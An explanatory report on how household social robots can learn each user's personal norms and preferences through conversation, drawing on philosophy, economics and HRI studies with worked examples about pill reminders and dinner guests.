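# How social robots can learn a person's own norms and preferences from conversation

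## Personal norms, preferences and social norms

A social robot's work is mainly to interact with people through speech, gesture or presence. Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026) describes Paro, a robot seal for older people with dementia, which uses scripted responses to hold a basic conversation and reminds its users to drink water and take their medication. The interviewer imagines a version of Paro that has learned that Sally, who is 96, resists reminders unless they come after a favourite song. Researchers in robotics, psychology and AI are working towards robots that can learn how a particular person wants them to behave, and conversation is one way to learn this.

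A household robot might remind two people, Joan and Pieter, to take their pills at eight in the evening. One night, a guest is at the table at eight. Joan wants the robot to interrupt anyway, because she forgets otherwise and all her friends know about the pills. Pieter has told the robot never to interrupt him when he has company. On a smaller matter, Joan prefers a spoken reminder, while Pieter prefers a chime.

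### Preferences, norms and values

Joan's liking for speech is a preference, meaning that she likes it better than the other options but doesn't claim that anyone ought to comply. If someone is asleep next door, the robot can use the chime instead, and Joan loses a little comfort but has no grounds for complaint. Pieter's instruction is a personal norm, a rule one person holds about what the robot must, may or must not do in a given context. If the robot announces his pills in front of the guest, the interruption wrongs him even if he then takes them on time.

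The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, argues that resentment presupposes a breach of expectations we consider legitimate. She thinks it irrational to resent a malfunctioning computer, but reasonable to resent the seller who kept quiet about a fault they should have known about. On that view, Pieter's complaint is against whoever built the robot or set it up, while Joan, with her chime, has no complaint against anyone.

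One might object that people trade off their norms as well. Economists have written exactly this into a model of choice. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, give person *i* the following utility for an action *a*:

$$U_i(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma S_i(a) + \delta P_i(a)$$

Here π(*a*) is the money the action brings, and *V* is what that money is worth to the person. *S* is how appropriate the person believes society finds the action, and *P* is how appropriate the person finds it, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The weights γ and δ measure how much the person cares about each. If enough money is at stake, the formula's best action can be one the person thinks is wrong.

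So the difference can't be that norms never give way. A better place to put it is in who may do the trading. Pieter is free to decide that tonight the pill matters more than his rule. A robot that decides this for him has treated his rule as a preference with a large weight. (Wording is a poor guide to which of the two a robot has heard. "I'd rather you didn't talk while people are here" could be a mild preference or a polite prohibition.)

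Values are broad aims, such as privacy or independence, that give a person reasons for their preferences and norms. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values. But a robot can't deduce a person's norm from the value alone. Joan and Pieter may both care about independence, but Joan may welcome a reminder because it lets her manage without a carer, while Pieter may object to a reminder in company because it makes him look as though he needs one.

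### Which conditions a personal norm lacks

Custom supports Pieter. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for robots that must respect unspoken norms, lists avoiding interruption as a rule of etiquette. Such a rule is a social norm, which people follow because they believe that others in their group follow it and expect them to do the same.

Bicchieri's definition is more exact. Let *R* be a rule for situations of type *S*, where the people involved have partly conflicting interests but could all gain by cooperating. *R* is a social norm in a population *P* if, for a large enough part of *P*, each individual *i* meets two conditions:

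1. **Contingency.** *i* knows that *R* exists and applies to situations of type *S*.
2. **Conditional preference.** *i* prefers to conform to *R* in those situations, provided that *i* holds two beliefs:
   - *Empirical expectations*: enough people in *P* conform to *R*.
   - *Normative expectations*: enough people in *P* expect *i* to conform. For some people this isn't sufficient, and they must also believe that the others prefer them to conform and may punish or reward them.

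A norm can exist on this definition while nobody follows it, if people stand ready to conform but believe that the others don't.

A personal norm meets the first condition, since Pieter knows his rule and when it applies, but it lacks the conditional preference. Bicchieri gives the example of brushing her teeth, which she would keep doing even if most people stopped, because she has independent reasons for it. She says the same of moral norms. Other people may have expectations about a personal norm (Pieter's friends may also dislike interruptions), but his commitment doesn't depend on them.

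This gives a test that a robot could pose as a question. It could ask Pieter whether he would still object if he learned that the robots at all his friends' tables speak up and nobody minds. If he would no longer object, he was relying on a social norm, and if he still would, the norm is his own. In Bicchieri's definition, the person with the preference is also the one who conforms, but here the robot conforms, so the test has to ask about Pieter's wish that the robot comply. The question may also be new to Pieter, so he may work out his answer on the spot. Discussing a similar question about truth-telling, Bicchieri remarks that the person has probably never considered it before.

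The distinction affects how a robot should update the norms it has learned. In *Handling robot sociality*, Ribino, Lodato and Infantino used a definition of a social norm like Bicchieri's and programmed a simulated humanoid to drop a social value such as politeness once other people had failed to meet its expectations often enough. That is a sensible way to drop a social norm, but it would be a mistake with Pieter's rule, because other people's manners are no evidence about his rule.

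Social norms are still useful as default norms, the rules a robot follows until a person says otherwise, as Joan has. Her case is also a better test of the robot than Pieter's, because a robot that behaves well towards Pieter may only be following custom. For the same reason, the benchmark *LUDIUS* (2026) reverses the household rules in 11 episodes to test whether models that passed under the familiar rules also obey the unfamiliar ones.

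Psychologists use "personal norm" differently. In the tradition of Shalom Schwartz, whose model is set out in *Normative influences on altruism*, it means a rule about one's own conduct that one feels morally obliged to follow and guilty for breaking. In work on robots, the rule is more often about how the robot should treat the person who holds it. Pieter feels no guilt when the robot interrupts. From here on, this report uses the term in the robot sense.

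In both senses, a personal norm is independent of other people's expectations, but the good evidence for that independence concerns Schwartz's sense. Bašić and Verrina had people rate every possible action in four money games twice, once by society's opinion and once by their own. The two sets of ratings correlated but differed substantially within individuals in all four games. About four weeks later, the same people played the games in a laboratory, and their own ratings helped predict their choices even after the analysis controlled for money and the social ratings. The decisions were real, but they involved only dividing and deducting small sums. The games don't show whether people's rules for machines are as independent of social norms.

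### Testimony and belief

When Pieter tells the robot his rule, he gives it what Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, call normative testimony, which is a person's statement of a norm. They distinguish this from normative belief, which is what the person actually holds to be permitted or forbidden. In their example, Karli says, "Do not share my medical records." An agent might infer that Karli believes it wrong to share her prescriptions with her mother, but she might be happy for her mother to know and never have needed to mention the exception. Olson and colleagues conclude that an agent is estimating when it infers a person's belief from their statement.

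Most of the uncertainty in the example is about scope, meaning the actions, people, places and times to which a norm applies. Pieter said "company", but he didn't say whether that includes Joan's sister or the district nurse, or whether the rule holds if the kitchen is on fire. He had no list of such cases in mind, and nobody could draw up a complete one. So every norm learned through elicitation (getting a person to reveal norms or preferences, by asking or by prompting a reaction) is an estimate, even when the person was sincere and the robot heard every word.

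A person may also misreport their own norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes what someone believes people ought to do from what that person believes others think people ought to do. When asked about guests, Pieter might recite good manners instead of giving his own view. People might also make the opposite error and report views more unusual than the ones they hold. Bašić and Verrina acknowledge that they could have caused this in some participants by telling them to answer independently of the opinion of others, though they found no sign of it in their data.

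Personal norms also lack an outside standard to check answers against. Bašić and Verrina could pay participants €0.30 each time their rating of society's opinion matched the most common answer, but for this reason they could not pay for accuracy about a personal norm. The closest a robot can come to a check is to predict a held-out decision, a choice by the person that it did not use in learning about them. Even this check is imperfect, because in some studies reported in the encyclopedia, people's conduct diverged from their stated beliefs. A failed prediction may mean that the robot has Pieter's rule wrong or that Pieter doesn't follow it.

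### Fixed rules, observation and conversation

If asking yields only estimates, one could question whether a robot should ask at all. The simplest alternative is a fixed set of rules for everyone. Fixed rules are predictable and take none of the user's time, and they would work well if people wanted much the same things.

Some early evidence suggests that people differ in how human-like they want a robot to be. Huang and Moore (2023), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, surveyed 68 people in Sheffield, three quarters of them under 35, about how human-like a robot should be on a scale from 1 to 5. With no job specified, the average was 1.9 for its look and 3.1 for its voice. People wanted a very human-like voice for a language teacher (4.3) but not for a home carer (2.9), while their answers about looks hardly changed with the job. People also disagreed about the same job. The standard deviation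 for the home carer's voice was 1.3, so many people must have answered at least a point away from the average, and a robot built to the average would suit few of them.

Huang and Moore also brought participants into the laboratory to talk with a real robot, and 45 had done so by the time they reported. When someone agreed to hear another joke, the robot replied "sweet", which some participants found childish and insincere and others found light-hearted. All these results are preliminary. The survey asked about imagined robots, and because participants answered each question only once, it can't distinguish lasting preferences from careless answers. The results also concern preferences rather than norms, since no participant in Sheffield said that a robot would wrong them by using a voice they disliked.

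A robot could instead learn by watching what each person does. Prohibitions are hard to learn this way, because when people obey one, there is nothing to observe. Bicchieri points out that when a behaviour is absent, an observer can't tell whether a norm forbids it without finding out what people believe and expect. If nobody mentions Pieter's pills at dinner, the robot can't tell whether the subject is forbidden or just doesn't interest anyone. Guests may also come only a few times a year, so the robot would learn slowly.

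There is a mathematical difficulty too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the model that engineers most often use to infer preferences from choices, in which the probability that a person picks option *c* grows with its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for them. The choices depend only on β multiplied by the utility. Reverse the sign of both and every probability stays the same, so a person who reliably chooses what they like looks exactly like one who reliably chooses what they hate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that a bias towards simpler explanations does not remove the ambiguity. Engineers escape it by assuming that people are roughly rational, and people depart from rationality in systematic ways. (In principle the same doubt hangs over speech, but few people answer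 a plain question with the opposite of what they want.)

Conversation can reveal the reason behind a choice. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2022) proposes alignment dialogues, in which an agent and its user try to reach or restore agreement about what the agent should do. In the paper's invented example, a user named John tells his support agent that he dislikes his exercise schedule. The agent asks whether he has lost the motivation to exercise, and he says he hasn't, but wants more variety and would like to swim. A log of skipped sessions would have fitted either explanation, and the two call for opposite responses. Chen and colleagues add that behavioural data show what a person does now, while John may want help with something he is not yet doing. Conversation can also cover exceptions and rare cases, since a robot can ask what a person would want in a fire before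 one happens. The robot stores the answers in a user model, its record of one person's norms, preferences, values and circumstances.

Learning from conversation takes time and effort that users may not want to spend, and what they say can mislead the robot. Chen and colleagues therefore describe a balance between how much the agent asks and how much the user is willing to give.

Until recently, a robot such as Paro could hardly have held John's conversation, because somebody would have had to script it. A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on text that can hold a conversation and turn it into rules or plans. With an LLM, a robot can ask an open question, let the person answer in their own words and follow up on the answer. But fluency doesn't give the robot knowledge of the person. *Teachy Mini* (2026) compares two versions of an LLM tutoring robot. The version with a knowledge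 base called learners by name 86 times, adapted its teaching to their preferences 5 times (once by asking whether to start with an overview or go straight to practice questions) and gave no false information. The version without a knowledge base never used learners' names or adapted to their preferences, and it gave false information 10 times. Olson and colleagues also object that LLMs are open to manipulation and lack a theoretical foundation for reasoning about norms, so they use explicit logic for that reasoning.

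## Deciding what the robot may adapt to one person

Before a robot learns anything from Joan and Pieter, somebody has to decide which of its behaviours their answers may change. If Pieter tells the robot to stop talking at dinner, it should obey him. If he tells it to stop braking when people step in front of it, it should refuse, however much the stopping annoys him. A designer can settle most of these cases in advance by sorting behaviours into three groups:

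- Fixed behaviours are the same for everyone, because safety, the law or other people's rights depend on them.
- Default behaviours follow a default norm, which the user may override.
- Open behaviours wait until the robot has asked.

The hard choice is usually between a default and a question, and it turns on what happens when the default is wrong. A default does little harm if the person notices the mistake at once and can correct it with a word. If the mistake stays hidden, or nobody can undo it, the robot should ask first. Five behaviours in Joan and Pieter's home come out like this:

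1. Stopping when someone steps in front of the robot is fixed. Pieter might accept the risk of a bruise for himself, but the next person in the way could be Joan or a guest.
2. Recording guests' conversation is fixed as well. Joan might like a record because she forgets what people tell her, but she can't consent on her guests' behalf. The guests can, so the fixed rule is that the robot records nobody who hasn't agreed.
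3. Announcing pills in front of company gets a default, which is to stay quiet. An announcement reveals something medical, and many people would find it rude. But Joan might miss a dose before she discovers the default, so the robot should tell her about it on the first day.
4. Choosing between speech and a chime also gets a default. Either will do, since a wrong guess costs mild irritation at most.
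5. Telling Joan's daughter that Joan has missed a dose stays open until Joan answers. The robot can't take the message back, and Joan may never learn that it sent one. Silence isn't clearly safer, because Joan may be counting on her daughter to hear.

### Where default norms come from

Designers can write the defaults themselves, from their own sense of good manners. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose asking the community as well. They showed 80 people online pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and gave them up to a minute per picture to type their answers. One group typed what people are supposed to do there (prescriptions), and the other typed what people aren't allowed to do (prohibitions). The researchers took the ten most common answers of each type for each of eight places. Seventy of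 the 80 prescriptions and 37 of the 80 prohibitions came up for only one place, so a robot can't assume that the library's rules apply in the kitchen.

In a second experiment, 100 people judged whether various actions fitted a place's rules. Nearly everyone recognised the place's prescriptions, but people recognised its prohibitions less reliably and more slowly. Malle and colleagues intend such a list only as a starting point, which the robot would refine by proposing actions and hearing whether users approve. One weakness is that the participants described how people, not robots, should behave. Guests at a table may overhear each other without giving offence but may object to a robot that listens in.

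A default in words also leaves details unspecified, such as how many metres count as "a polite distance". In *SONAR*, Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024) built a control system for social robots that is intended to fill in such details. SONAR uses the belief-desire-intention model, in which a program keeps separate records of what it treats as true (beliefs), its goals (desires) and what it has started to do (intentions). Every 0.2 seconds it collects data from the robot's sensors, which it turns into beliefs, such as that a man called Davide has said hello.

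Fuzzy rules then give the scene a social meaning. In fuzzy logic a measurement can belong to several categories at once, so two metres might count as a "low" distance to degree 0.8 and as "medium" to degree 0.2. From such degrees SONAR estimates how far the situation concerns duty, sociality or one of six other themes. Next it checks its norms, each of which has a condition, a label and a target:

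$$\langle \text{at social distance} \wedge \text{social situation} \wedge \text{not yet greeted},\ \text{obligation},\ \text{greet} \rangle$$

When the condition holds, SONAR adopts the goal of greeting the person, chooses a plan and starts to carry it out. Other rules determine how the robot greets the person, such as how loudly it speaks.

SONAR can also learn what the words in a rule mean. It represents "medium distance" as a trapezoid over the possible distances, with full membership between a lower bound *c*ₗ and an upper bound *c*ᵤ and partial membership on either side. Once it has enough observations from one type of situation, it shifts and stretches the trapezoid towards

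$$\frac{c_l + c_u}{2} = \bar{x}, \qquad c_u - c_l = \sigma$$

where *x̄* is the mean of the observed distances and σ their standard deviation. If people in a home stand 1.2 metres apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, then "medium" comes to mean roughly 1.05 to 1.35 metres. The rule that contains the word stays as it was. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad leave the learning of new obligations and prohibitions to other methods, so SONAR could learn what counts as a quiet voice in Pieter's home but not that he forbids reminders in company.

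The researchers tested the system with 25 adults at Delft University of Technology, who each talked twice with Nao, a small humanoid robot, for up to ten minutes each time. One version only replied to what the person said. The other used the same language model plus 16 norms and rules of behaviour that the researchers had written by hand. Participants greeted the robot, played a captain, told it something personal, looked at an object and said goodbye. The robot with norms produced the expected behaviour in 77% of cases on average, but its accuracy was 63% when behaviour at the wrong moment was counted as an error. For example, it sometimes deferred to a "captain" because it had seen the captain's hat lying on the table.

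Participants rated the robot with norms as more considerate and its behaviour as more appropriate. In the abstract, the researchers also claim higher trust, but the questionnaire showed no significant difference in perceived trust, only a greater willingness to follow the robot's advice. It's hard to attribute any of these results to the norms, because the robot with norms also started conversations and moved more expressively. The researchers had also switched off the adaptation because they could see each participant for only one session.

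They tested adaptation in simulation instead, with two invented societies whose members differed in how far apart they stood, how loudly they spoke and how much they moved. Each dataset held 1,000 interactions spread evenly over eight types of situation. The robot first adjusted after the 73rd interaction when it needed ten observations per type, and after the 313th when it needed 40. Its errors then fell close to zero if it always recognised the situation, and stayed low but varied more if it misread one situation in five. This is fast for a robot that watches a whole society, but Pieter has guests so rarely that his robot could need years to collect ten observations.

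### Borrowing from similar users

A robot could get a better default for Pieter from people who resemble him. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, propose this for AI assistants because they doubt that people answer honestly when asked often. In their example, a weather app requests access to a user's contacts before showing the weather, and the user agrees against their real wishes because they are in a hurry.

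Collaborative filtering, a method familiar from recommender systems, fills in a person's missing answers from the answers of similar people. Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, tested it on a survey in which 1,737 people rated how acceptable it was for a smart assistant to share various kinds of data, from 1 to 5. For two people *u* and *v*, the method adds up their differences over the set *C* of questions that both answered:

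$$\text{sep}(u, v) = \sum_{x \in C} |p_u(x) - p_v(x)|$$

It then picks everyone who matches *u* exactly, adds the next closest people if there are fewer than five, and averages their answers to the question *u* hasn't answered.

The predictions missed the real answers by 0.60 points on average, compared with 1.04 for using the survey average for everyone and 1.61 for guessing at random. For the 100 people whose own answers varied most, the error rose to 0.75, still well below the survey average's 1.29. This is the more encouraging result, because these people have the most to gain from personal defaults. The predictions were also better when the similar users agreed with each other, so a robot could ask the person when those users disagree.

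The formula adds up differences without dividing by the number of questions both people answered. As a result, someone who has only five questions in common with Pieter and agrees with him on all five is rated closer to him than someone who agrees on 59 out of 60. A larger problem is that the method needs answers from Pieter. The main test used about 71 answers from each person, and a new robot has none from him.

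Serramia and colleagues use two thresholds to turn predictions into norms. On a scale from −1 to 1, they might forbid an action below −0.25, permit one above 0.25 and create no norm in between, where the device can ask for consent. A designer can use these thresholds to separate default behaviours from those left open. In a test, 47 people each answered 32 questions, then rated the predicted norms as significantly more appropriate than randomly generated ones. However, the predictions closed only 24% of the gap between the random norms' ratings and a perfect score.

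The thresholds also erase the distinction between disliking something and forbidding it, since any strong enough dislike becomes a prohibition. The earlier proposal went further and turned strong approval into an obligation, while the later paper turns it only into a permission. The permission is the better choice, because Joan likes spoken reminders very much but has never said that the robot must speak.

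### Starting from simulated people

If no real users have answered yet, a designer can simulate some. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an LLM play 1,000 people with census-based backgrounds, plan a week for each of them and react to an assistant's suggestions. They used the resulting examples, about 100,000 in total, to train a small language model to recognise which kinds of preference matter at a given moment, such as timing, tone or how much the assistant may do unasked.

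In simulation, the training raised the share of moments at which the assistant correctly chose to speak or stay silent from 14% to 82%. Increasing the number of personas from 10 to 100 helped a good deal, but increasing it to 1,000 didn't help further. The scores also depended heavily on which LLM played the users. With individual adaptation, the trained assistant got 88% of its timing decisions right when the LLM that had generated the training data played the users, but only 55% and 40% when two other LLMs did. A designer therefore can't infer from the simulation how well the assistant would time its interruptions for a real household.

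The assistant then adapts to each user without further training. When someone rejects a suggestion, the program compares the model's internal activity *h* on the rejected reply with its activity on the user's description of what they wanted. It keeps the average difference *v* for each kind of preference *k* and adds it to later activity with a strength α, which grows with repeated complaints and fades without them:

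$$h' = h + \sum_k \alpha_k v_k$$

Xuan and colleagues also showed 34 people illustrated everyday scenes, each with a reply from the personalised assistant and one from a non-personalised baseline. Participants preferred the personalised reply in 62% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. But the personalised replies were tailored to simulated personas that participants knew nothing about. The result is evidence that training on personas gives better defaults, though we can learn little from it about how well the replies fit the person choosing. In a second part, the same people rated an assistant that learned from their feedback higher than one that didn't on measures including trust and comfort. The groups were too small for a reliable comparison, and everyone judged storyboards rather than a robot in the room.

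### One reward for preferences and norms

Joan and Pieter's reactions will keep correcting the defaults after the robot arrives. A common way to use such reactions is reinforcement learning, which gives a program a number, called the reward, for each thing it does. The program learns to maximize its total reward. Malle and colleagues point out that an ordinary reward doesn't distinguish other people's personal preferences from the community's norms.

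Suppose Pieter scolds the robot for interrupting, and the robot records a reward of −1. That number doesn't show why he objected, and the reason determines where the lesson applies. If he was defending good manners, it applies in every home. If he was stating his own rule, it applies to him, and if he was merely tired, it may not apply tomorrow.

Some of the methods that Malle and colleagues review separate norms from idiosyncrasies by how many people behave the same way. This keeps one person's quirks out of everyone's defaults, but it doesn't show which quirks that person's robot must follow. Malle and colleagues observe that many people put milk in their coffee without demanding it of each other, so a common habit needn't be a norm. Conversely, Pieter insists on his rule, though few people may share it.

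Their own notation keeps the two properties apart. They write a norm as

$$N = \langle S, C, A, D_f, P \rangle$$

where *S* is a community, *C* a context and *A* an action. *D* says whether people prescribe or prohibit the action, *f* how strongly they demand it, and *P* how widely they comply. Under their definition a single person's rule isn't a norm at all, because enough members of a community have to demand it. But a designer could borrow the notation and let *S* contain only Pieter. His rule would then carry a strong prohibition whatever his neighbours do, while Joan's liking for speech would carry almost no force. Malle and colleagues also cite a proposal to add explicit operators for what an agent must and must not do to reinforcement learning. With such an operator, Pieter's rule could rule out an action before the robot adds up rewards, so that no amount of convenience outweighs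 it.

### Seven troubles with obedient robots

Most of these methods start from what many people do or approve of. Two philosophers list seven ways that robots following such norms can go wrong. They argue from social science and invented cases, so their list shows what could happen but not how often.

Learning personal norms helps most with the tyranny of the majority. If 51% of users want a robot to follow a rule and 49% don't, a vote forces the rule on nearly half of them, whereas a robot that learns from each person can give both groups what they want. Learning also helps with norm bias, where designers mistake their own group's customs for everybody's. The philosophers imagine a receptionist robot that politely asks visitors to uncover their faces, which offends some Muslim women. A robot that learns can stop asking a woman who objects, but only after offending her, and a receptionist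 meets new people all day, so better defaults still matter.

Letting people change defaults also reduces paternalism, though the maker can still be paternalistic in choosing which norms to fix. The philosophers' example is a robot that ignores commands containing swear words because its maker thinks people shouldn't swear. Pieter can tell the robot to drop this rule if politeness is a default, but not if the maker has fixed it.

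Whether two of these problems affect the robot depends on how it learns. The first is pluralistic ignorance, in which people keep following a norm that many of them privately dislike, because each believes the others support it. One study found that students drank heavily for this reason. The robot could avoid the problem by asking Pieter privately what he wants, but would reproduce it by learning from how he behaves with his friends. The second is outdated norms. Many Europeans gave up handshakes within weeks when COVID-19 spread, and a robot with last year's etiquette would have kept offering its hand. One user can correct a robot faster than a society can change its customs, but only if they remember that the robot still has the old rule.

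People often keep habits they would reject on reflection, because changing them takes effort. A robot that adapts to people may reinforce these habits. Suppose it asks Joan about cooking and Pieter about money, because those were the questions each of them answered in the first month. Neither chose this division, but the robot now repeats it every day and can cite their own answers to justify it. A robot that followed a general rule might have asked both of them about both subjects.

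Robots can also change norms simply by being present. In a 2019 YouGov survey, more than half of virtual assistant users said they were rude to their assistants, and some researchers worry that such habits carry over to conversations with people. Learning one person's preferences doesn't prevent this and could speed it up, since a robot that adapts to curt commands removes a reason to be polite. The robot's influence also complicates the idea of learning what Pieter wants, because after a year it will have partly shaped his wishes.

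### Whose norm governs a shared home

A majority can also form within one household. None of the studies above tested this. The Delft participants met the robot one at a time, the privacy survey collected individual answers, and Xuan and colleagues designed their assistant for a single user. Serramia and colleagues mention that families often share one smart speaker and suggest that norms could help to reach a consensus, but they give no procedure. The following argument about what would be reasonable therefore has no experimental support.

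Many apparent conflicts disappear if the robot records whom each norm protects. Joan lets the robot announce her pills and Pieter forbids it to announce his, so it can follow both rules at the same table. Real conflicts arise when one action affects two people. If Joan wants a loud reminder while Pieter is asleep on the sofa, the robot should let him sleep and use a chime or a tap on her arm, which would nearly satisfy her preference. If both have firm rules, the robot can look for an action that breaks neither, such as showing Joan the reminder on a screen. If there is none, it should ask them to settle the matter between themselves, preferably before the next dinner. It should not average their preferences, because a reminder at half volume may wake Pieter and still be too quiet for Joan to hear.

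A visitor has no user model, so the robot should follow ordinary social norms with her. She can tell it to keep its distance from her, but she can't change what it does for Joan. Being family doesn't entitle Joan's sister to a list of Joan's pills. The hosts' authority is also limited, and they can't waive a visitor's right not to be recorded.

Deciding who may adapt the robot is harder when the user is a child. A six-year-old can choose the robot's voice, and her parents can decide when it stops playing with her. But parents shouldn't control everything that concerns their child. If a fifteen-year-old talks to the robot about a friend, a rule that it must report every word to her father gives him control over what she said in confidence. A sensible default would keep such talk private unless someone is in danger, and the robot should tell her about that exception before she confides in it.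 Families and the law should settle how much parents control at each age, and it would be unwise to let the robot infer this from whoever gives it the most instructions.

### Deference and its limits

The case for deferring to the user starts from the liberal principle that people may live as they choose as long as they don't harm others. Pieter doesn't need a good reason for wanting silence at dinner. He also knows things the designer doesn't, such as which friend gossips. People also want this control. All 25 participants in the Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad experiment agreed that future robots should be controllable, although most were university researchers, whose views may not be typical.

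Harm to others is the clearest reason for limits, and it justifies most of the fixed group. Harm to the user is more difficult. If Pieter says, "Stop reminding me about pills," he may mean only the vitamin he has given up on, forgetting that the robot also reminds him about his heart medicine. Or he may just want to end the conversation. The robot has good reason to ask once whether he means the heart medicine too, and to explain what will change. If he says yes, it should stop. To overrule him at that point, a designer would need evidence that he can't make the decision, for example because of advanced dementia. The robot shouldn't infer this on its own from his refusal of the reminders.

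## Asking people about their norms

Once a designer has decided which behaviours Joan and Pieter may change, the robot has to find out what they want. It could ask Pieter what he values, read him a list of options, or describe a dinner party and ask for his reaction. It could do this on the day he unpacks it or wait until after a guest has visited. Each choice affects how much he reveals and how soon he tires of the questions.

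The most detailed evidence here comes from Pei-Yu Chen and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and the University of Twente, who proposed alignment dialogues and then ran two studies of how people react to them. Both studies used written dialogues about healthy habits such as exercise and diet. No participant spoke to a robot or gave one rules about guests, so applying the results to Joan and Pieter takes some guesswork.

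### How alignment dialogues began

Researchers who study conversation already used "alignment" to describe how two people talking tend to settle on the same words and even copy each other's posture. Chen and colleagues use it to mean agreement between agent and user, an idea they took partly from research on teams, which perform better when their members understand the task in the same way. An agent can't inspect its user's understanding, so it has to ask. Others had already built user models through conversation, as Berka and colleagues did with visually impaired people who needed help with navigation. But a user model may become outdated within months, and Chen and colleagues wanted a way to keep it current.

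They trace a mismatch between agent and user to bad reasoning from correct information, to information that was wrong from the start, or to a change in the user's surroundings, mood or wishes. Suppose the robot mentions Pieter's pills at one of his dinners. It may not have counted one quiet guest as company, it may have misheard the rule, or Pieter may have told this friend about the pills last week and no longer mind. The robot should find out which of these happened before it revises anything it has learned.

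Their dialogue has two main parts. In the support conversation, the agent and user decide what to do now, such as moving a run to tomorrow. In the user-model conversation, the agent asks about deeper reasons and decides what to remember. If Pieter tells the robot to be quiet, it can just obey, or it can also ask whether he wants the same with every guest. Most of the problems in Chen and colleagues' first study came from user-model questions like this one.

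### Telling people what the robot records

To explain his rule about pills, Pieter may have to mention his illness or a friend who gossips. So before its first question, the robot should tell him what it records, how long it keeps the recording, who can see it and how he can delete it. It might say, "I'll write down the rules you give me and then delete the recording. Only you can see the rules, and you can ask me to read them out or delete them." This has to be true, so a robot that sends his voice to a company's servers would have to tell him.

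In *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2023) ran four focus groups in which 17 volunteers from northern Italy, aged 15 to 29, designed home robots that would respect their owners' values. The researchers gave the example of a robot that knows what it may tell guests. Participants mostly wanted practical help. Six of their 12 designs could clean and five worked as butlers, while only four offered companionship as an important feature.

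Participants' greatest fear was that the robot would break its rules and hurt someone. Privacy came second, and they repeatedly asked that the robot process its data at home and send nothing to outside services. Seven designs could still use the home's own sensors, so people apparently worried less about the sensing than about where the data went. Participants had designed one robot to be completely quiet, but after thinking about the risks, they changed it so that people nearby would notice it. Making the robot noticeable would also help Pieter's guests, because they can't object to a microphone they don't know about.

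Deleting recordings has a precedent in research. For *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) emailed participants a consent form that covered video recording, and deleted the videos after transcribing them. But those participants had agreed to one session of about an hour and a half. Pieter will live with the robot for years and forget what it told him on the first day, so it should repeat the notice from time to time.

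Pieter's agreement to one use of his answers doesn't cover every other use. In the dissertation *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, Chen (2026) explored whether an agent could share what users tell it with health professionals. Medical experts thought this could help with early diagnosis and delicate subjects. Pieter might welcome it, or he might be telling the robot things he keeps from his doctor, so the robot should ask him about this use separately.

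Even with permission, a robot can make people uneasy by mentioning what it has noticed. One participant in Chen and colleagues' focus groups complained about an agent, "It looks like it keeps noticing everything I'm doing."

### Asking about values or about cases

Those focus groups took place online with 13 adults, whose average age was 26. Participants read six stories about John, the invented user who wanted more variety in his exercise, and imagined themselves in his place. Each story came with one or two versions of the conversation that might follow. In four of the stories, John departs from his plans because of bad weather, his mood, a birthday party or a change in what he wants to do. In another, the agent rightly suggests that he cycle to work but gives his health as the reason, when he does it for the environment. In the last, the agent keeps telling him to exercise after he has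 refused several times.

Some versions stayed with practical matters, while in others the agent also asked about values. If John wouldn't run because of the rain, for example, more questions might reveal that he valued comfort. Most participants preferred the versions without these questions. Chen and colleagues report that participants found the questions annoying or irrelevant, even when they understood their purpose. When the agent acknowledged John's values instead of asking about them, participants found it sarcastic or passive-aggressive. One said that a dialogue "just gives me guilt" because the agent seemed to ask whether health mattered more than comfort. Another couldn't see why the agent would note that convenience was important.

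Some of the bad feeling came from the wording. Participants felt judged when the agent described John's food as unhealthy, and one objected to the term "cheat meal". The study involved 13 young adults reading about somebody else, so it can't show how common these reactions would be. It also doesn't establish what caused them. Chen and colleagues suggest that values may be too abstract, that the conversation may have become too personal too quickly, that the timing may have been wrong, or that people may hear a request for reasons as a demand to justify themselves.

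John had also failed to do what he intended. When Pieter tells the robot how it should behave, he hasn't broken a resolution, so he has less reason to feel guilty. He could still find the question intrusive.

An invented example shows what a robot would learn from each approach. Pieter has told the robot not to interrupt when he has company, and it needs to determine which situations the rule covers.

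In one version, the robot asks Pieter directly about a value. "You don't want me to interrupt when you have company," it says. "Is privacy important to you?" Pieter says of course it is. "Is it more important than your health?" the robot asks. He says he supposes not, and asks what the robot is getting at.

In the other version, the robot starts with a specific case. It asks, "Suppose Joan's sister is here for dinner and your pills are due. May I sound the chime?" Pieter says the chime is fine, because nobody knows what it means. "And if the only visitor is the nurse, may I say it aloud?" He says yes, since she already knows about the pills.

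The robot learns from the direct questions that Pieter endorses privacy, as nearly everybody does, and that he ranks it below health when pressed. It might conclude that it may announce his pills after all, which he has just forbidden. It learns from the case that a chime doesn't count as an interruption and that the nurse doesn't count as company. It also hears, without asking, that both answers depend on who knows about the pills. It can use that reason to guess at other cases, such as whether to read out a letter from the hospital while friends are there.

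The robot can't tell from this case whether Pieter would mind his friends hearing about his money. A question about values could help here if the robot ties it to what he has said, for example, "Is it mainly that you don't want people to know about your health?"

The Italian focus groups give some further support for starting with cases, because they suggest that people can decide who should give a robot orders without having thought about its values. Abbo and Belpaeme concluded that people are largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might not match their own values, and so don't worry about it. But participants had definite opinions when asked whom a robot should obey if two people gave it conflicting orders. Nine of the 12 design teams wanted an owner or administrator in charge, and four proposed permissions that would let other users authorise particular actions.

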